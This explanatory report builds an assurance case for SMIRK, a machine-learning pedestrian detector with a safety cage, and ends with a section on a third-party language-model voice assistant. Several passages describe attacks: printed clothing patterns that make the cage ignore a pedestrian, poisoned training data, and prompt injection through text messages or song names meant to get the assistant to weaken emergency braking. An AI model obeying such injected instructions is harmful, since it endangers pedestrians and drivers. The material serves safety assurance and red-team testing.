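The cage is there because the hazard analysis found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something harmless, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but has almost no chance of counteracting a sudden emergency stop.

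The operating domain is deliberately tiny. The vehicle drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane rural roads, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian must be upright and move in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even so, the case needed 34 items, including arguments, data sets and test reports.

The simulator offered eight human figures. The developers used three for training and two for their own tests, and a different company tested the finished model on the other three: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

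### What the tests showed

These are the main results on the three figures that the model had never seen:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a pedestrian correctly found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
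| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its cage meets every requirement. But their written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs, while their test report uses a limit of 3% and doesn't explain the difference. One of the figures may be a mistake. If the written requirement is right, neither version passes, because the detector fails on false detections without the cage and on runs of misses with it.

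The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in about 9% of close images, which is above the 7% limit even though the average was 3.2%.

The detector missed men 2,600 times and women 87 times, in almost equal numbers of images. The construction worker is the only man in this part of the data, and his clothes are a more likely cause of the difference than his sex, because two of the three training figures were men.

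The test used 208,884 images, but nearly all of them show the same three figures, on 1,848 simulated walks. Even if SMIRK had detected all three figures perfectly, the test would show with 95% confidence only that any types of pedestrian SMIRK never detects make up less than 63% of pedestrians.

The developers also ran 25 scenarios with the whole braking system. SMIRK braked in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. Both count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking. In one, the car was travelling at 16 metres a second towards a runner who started 20 metres away, and it slowed by only 0.01 metres a second before impact. The car and runner would take about a second to meet, long enough for hard braking to remove much more speed, so the brakes probably came on very late. The test measured the delay between the radar's warning and the braking, which would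 be zero even if the radar warned too late.

Borg and colleagues state other limits. With the cage on, SMIRK found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. The cage is unreliable at close range, so it doesn't check objects within 10 metres. All the simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature, which real people would not.

### The top claim in full

Suppose a carmaker develops SMIRK further and wants to put it in a real car. From here on, every number is illustrative unless it comes from SMIRK's published results. The top claim might be:

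> In a car whose driver is watching the road, version 2.0 of the pedestrian detector and its safety cage triggers emergency braking for pedestrians on single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. In ordinary use, it fails to trigger braking in time for at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians on a collision course, and it brakes without cause at most once in 100,000 kilometres. An attacker who knows the whole design and has two weeks and £1,000, but can't touch the car or its training data, can prevent braking in at most 2 of every 100 driving scenarios.

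The claim mentions the driver because SMIRK was designed to assist one, and a driverless car would need a much lower limit on misses. It counts pedestrians instead of images because missing a person in one image may do no harm, but missing the same person in every image could be fatal.

The carmaker also has to justify the limits. It should work out from its own hazard analysis how many misses are acceptable, as in the stop-sign example. Borg and colleagues instead took their 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that SMIRK worked with that figure.

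The attacker's full knowledge is realistic, because anyone can download SMIRK's model, code and training images.

### Eight claims that support it

The next table divides the top claim into eight subclaims. All its figures are illustrative, and a real case would name a person where the table gives a job title.

| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance criterion | Strongest defeater | Responsible person | Event that reopens it |
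|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements: they cover the ways the component could cause harm | Hazard analysis that includes attackers; outside review | No serious finding remains open | Real pedestrians often walk in groups | System safety engineer | A new hazard or a wider operating domain |
| Performance: the component meets its limits in ordinary use | Track tests and recorded drives | No miss in 3,000 independent encounters; no needless braking in 300,000 km | The tests include too few different people and roads | Head of testing | Any change to the model |
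| Natural change: it copes with unusual clothes, partial views and dust on the lens | Tests at several levels of each condition | No miss in 300 encounters per condition | Conditions combine in ways nobody tested | Head of perception | Road records outside the tested range |
| Attack: the stated attacker can prevent braking in at most 2% of scenarios | Attack by an outside team with twice the budget | Upper bound of 2% at 95% confidence | Another team could find a better attack | Head of security | A newly published attack |
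| Integrity: nobody has tampered with the data or weights | Fingerprints, access records and a backdoor detector | Every file matches; two people approved each change; the detector finds nothing | A trusted contributor supplied poisoned data that looks normal | Head of data | A supplier reports a break-in |
| Fairness: each listed group gets adequate protection | Separate results for each group, with many people in each | No miss in 1,000 encounters per group | The list omits a group, such as wheelchair users | Product director | Accident records that show a difference |
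| Vehicle: the car brakes soon enough after the radar warning | Tests of the whole chain from sensors to brakes | Braking starts within 0.3 seconds in all 300 tests | The radar itself reports the pedestrian late | Vehicle safety engineer | A new radar, computer or set of brakes |
| Monitoring and change: the team notices problems and acts | Log of rejected objects; a practice shutdown | The team can switch the system off in every car within 24 hours | Nobody reviews a rejection that caused no accident | Operations manager | A missed review, or a year without renewal |

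The numbers of trials follow from the 3/*n* rule. The encounters must be independent, so 3,000 walks by three people wouldn't do.

SMIRK's developers could support the integrity claim unusually well. They trained the detector from scratch on images that their own scripts generated, so an assessor could run the scripts again and compare the images. A carmaker that uses photographs of real people can't regenerate its images this way and has to rely more on records of where the photographs came from. SMIRK still depends on outside software, including the simulator and the YOLOv5 code behind its detector.

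Monitoring is difficult because a car can't report a pedestrian it never detected. SMIRK's design offers a partial solution, since the radar still detects many of the people the camera system rejects. If the car saves the image whenever the camera system rejects something the radar detected, staff can check whether it was a person. This would not reveal pedestrians the radar missed.

### Following the claim about attacks

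The attacker in the top claim wants the car to keep driving towards a particular person, and can print patterns on clothes or roadside objects. The attacker could give the victim a jacket printed with such a pattern.

The safety cage may be the easiest target. Once it rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. A pattern that looks strange in one image could therefore turn off braking for the person wearing it. The construction worker example suggests that this can happen by accident.

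One condition of Yu and colleagues' case for SimLingo is that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. The carmaker can't adopt that condition here, because an attacker will choose the pattern, the road and the moment.

The carmaker sets its limit of 2% and then tests the claim as follows (the budget and results are illustrative):

1. An outside team receives the model, the code and the design, with four weeks and £2,000.
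2. The team first shows that its patterns fool a version of the system without defences.
3. The carmaker draws 400 scenarios at random from the operating domain, with different distances, speeds and directions of walking.
4. In each scenario, a dummy crosses a test track in plain clothes and then in the team's best pattern. The attack succeeds if the car brakes in time for the plain clothes but not for the pattern.

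The attack succeeds in three scenarios, or 0.75%. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.9%, so the result meets the criterion. The doubt about better patterns remains in the case as a defeater.

As with the stop-sign detectors, an attacker who knows which three scenarios work can wait for one of them. Suppose two people a year try this somewhere in the fleet, both prevent automatic braking, and the driver brakes in time nine times out of ten. The carmaker should expect about one collision every five years. The head of security has to put this estimate in the case, along with the guess of two attempts a year, and someone with the authority to delay the car has to accept or reject it.

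If the safety cage caused all three failures, the engineers may be able to fix them by making it check an object again in each new image. The outside team would then have to attack the new version, because it may have other weaknesses.

The carmaker needs a separate test for ghost braking. An attacker might put a lifelike figure in the road to make cars stop suddenly, and a system that is very good at finding pedestrians could be easier to fool this way.

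### When a result fails

SMIRK's published results already include a failure that can serve as an example. Suppose the carmaker keeps the old limits for now, and its new version also misses the construction worker in 9% of close images, above the 7% limit. The carmaker then has four choices.

The assurance case could narrow its claim to exclude people in work clothes. This is reasonable only if something stops the system from operating in the excluded conditions, as a light sensor can by switching it off at dusk. No sensor in SMIRK can identify a road worker ahead before the camera has recognised the person, and road workers are especially likely to be on the road. Narrowing the claim would make the case accurate without reducing the danger to those workers.

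The carmaker could add work clothes to the training data or make the cage less strict. A less strict cage might cause more ghost braking. Without the cage, about half of the 330 false detections within 80 metres were of pyramids, which the testers used as harmless objects. That is roughly 165 false detections in 5,880 images without a pedestrian, or 2.8%. The reported rate of 0.21% is much lower because it also counts the images that contain a pedestrian. After any change, the team would need new test figures, because its engineers would have used the construction worker to improve the model.

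The carmaker could also add protection around the component. When the radar still shows an object on a collision course but the cage rejects the image, the car could sound a warning and brake gently. A missed worker would have a better chance of escaping harm, and a harmless object would cause mild slowing instead of an emergency stop. This would also limit what an attacker gains by triggering the cage. In the hazard analysis, the carmaker would have to check whether even gentle braking could cause a rear-end collision.

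Finally, the carmaker could decide not to deploy the system. Drivers can still brake without SMIRK, so the carmaker should compare the same drivers with and without it. A system that misses some workers might still save lives overall, unless drivers rely on it and pay less attention. But the carmaker knows the cause and has affordable ways to address it, so it should retrain the component, add the gentle braking and delay the launch until both pass new tests.

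### Checking the case for gaps

A team can compare its case with published lists to see what it has forgotten. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases. The last column of the table applies this classification to the pedestrian detector.

| Part | Type | In the pedestrian detector's case |
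|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based: safe outright, or as safe as something else | Missing |
| Claim | Constrained: safe within stated conditions | The top claim |
| Claim | Capability-limited: safe because the system can't do certain things | Missing |
| Argument | Demonstrative: several safeguards together are enough | Detector, cage and driver |
| Argument | Comparative: no worse than a baseline | Missing |
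| Argument | Risk-based: the risk is below a limit | Performance and attack claims |
| Argument | Causal: the team found and removed the cause of a failure | Needed for the construction worker |
| Argument | Capability-oriented: the limits on the system hold | Missing |
| Argument | Normative: the team followed a recognised method | Use of AMLAS |
| Evidence | Empirical: tests, attacks and user studies | Most of the claims |
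| Evidence | Comparative: benchmarks against people or other systems | Missing |
| Evidence | Model-based: calculations and simulations of risk | Estimate of collisions from attacks |
| Evidence | Expert: structured professional judgement | Outside review of the hazards |
| Evidence | Formal: mathematical proof | Missing |
| Evidence | Operational: records from real use | Log of rejected objects |
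| Evidence | Mechanistic: how the model's workings produce its behaviour | Missing |

Lee and colleagues intend these types to overlap, and a good case doesn't need all of them, but two of the gaps matter here. The case should claim that the component can send only a brake signal, and that ordinary code prevents it from steering or accelerating. Even a model with a backdoor could then do harm only by braking when it shouldn't or failing to brake when it should.

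The case should also compare the car with and without the system. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver is no worse off than without it, whereas ghost braking is a new danger. This is a reason to set a strict limit on ghost braking, even if the detector then misses a few more people.

Mechanistic evidence would help explain why the cage rejects the construction worker. The engineers could change his clothes in the simulator, one item at a time, and see when the cage stops rejecting him. They could then look inside the cage's model to find out why that item matters.

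Lee and colleagues also found three common weaknesses in the studies. Many cases compare a system with a baseline without defining what is acceptable, many don't indicate how good their evidence is, and no more than 10% connect claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. The columns for acceptance criteria and reopening events address the first and third weaknesses. To address the second, the team should rate each item of evidence on independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and how well it represents real use. SMIRK's test images would score well on independence and reproducibility but badly on coverage.

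This classification is less useful for security. The review excluded security and privacy work that wasn't framed as AI or safety assurance, and a team could cover all 16 types without attacking its component.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical machines, provides another check. It ties every claim to six things: the system's configuration, its tasks, its physical body, its environment, who has authority over it, and the evidence. The top claim leaves gaps in two of them:

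- For a car, the body includes its tyres, its load and the position of the camera. A heavily loaded car takes longer to stop, so the claim needs a maximum load.
- The claim doesn't state who has authority over the system. It should specify whether the driver can override the braking, and who may switch the system back on after the operations manager has turned it off.

The survey also divides the work of making a machine trustworthy into four layers: the model, which proposes actions; the rest of the machine, which carries them out safely; the evidence, which supports the claims; and the people who run the machine, who keep those claims true after deployment. SMIRK's case is strongest on the model and weakest on the last layer, because nobody has deployed SMIRK.

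According to the survey, average delay isn't enough to assess a safety function, because a correct command can still come too late. For the vehicle claim, engineers therefore need to examine the slowest cases along the whole path from sensor to brakes. SMIRK's longest recorded time to process an image was 51.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels one metre. That time excludes delays from the radar, the brakes and the real car's computer. The illustrative limit of 0.3 seconds includes all of these, and the car travels almost six metres in that time.

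### When another company supplies a language model

Suppose the carmaker also adds a voice assistant that uses another company's language model over the internet. Drivers can ask it to change the car's settings, including those for emergency braking. The assistant's assurance case must make the same eight claims, but most of them need different evidence.

The supplier may change the assistant without notice, as with any hosted model, and Lee and colleagues point out that users can't predict or verify how the risks will change. The contract should therefore hold the supplier to the version named in the top claim, and the carmaker needs a way to turn the assistant off if the version changes, until it has tested the new one.

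Performance is also harder to measure. A pedestrian is either in the road or not, but people may disagree about whether "make the car less jumpy" is a request to weaken the emergency braking. The carmaker needs several people to judge such requests before the tests begin. It also has to repeat each request many times, because the model's response may vary.

To test the attack claim, the testers should use words instead of printed patterns, trying to give the assistant instructions through everything it reads, including text messages and song names. An attacker can make thousands of attempts at little cost, so the threat model needs to limit the number of attempts as well as the budget. The evidence for the integrity claim is the supplier's own statement or an assessor's report.

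The supplier may offer a comparison instead. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a new language model counts as safe because it matches widely used models on safety benchmarks. The carmaker shouldn't accept this argument by itself, because it doesn't show that the other models are safe enough, or that any of them can safely control a car's settings.

The most useful change is to rely more on limits that the carmaker controls. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits imposed from outside a model, such as filters and restricted access, from limits within it, such as a trained habit of refusing. The carmaker can inspect and test limits in its own code, but the next version of the model may refuse less often. The carmaker should therefore write its code so that the assistant can't weaken or switch off the emergency braking, whatever the driver or an attacker says. The pedestrian detector's case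 then doesn't depend on the language model. If the supplier won't fix the version or allow independent tests, the carmaker can still use the assistant for tasks that don't affect safety, such as choosing music.
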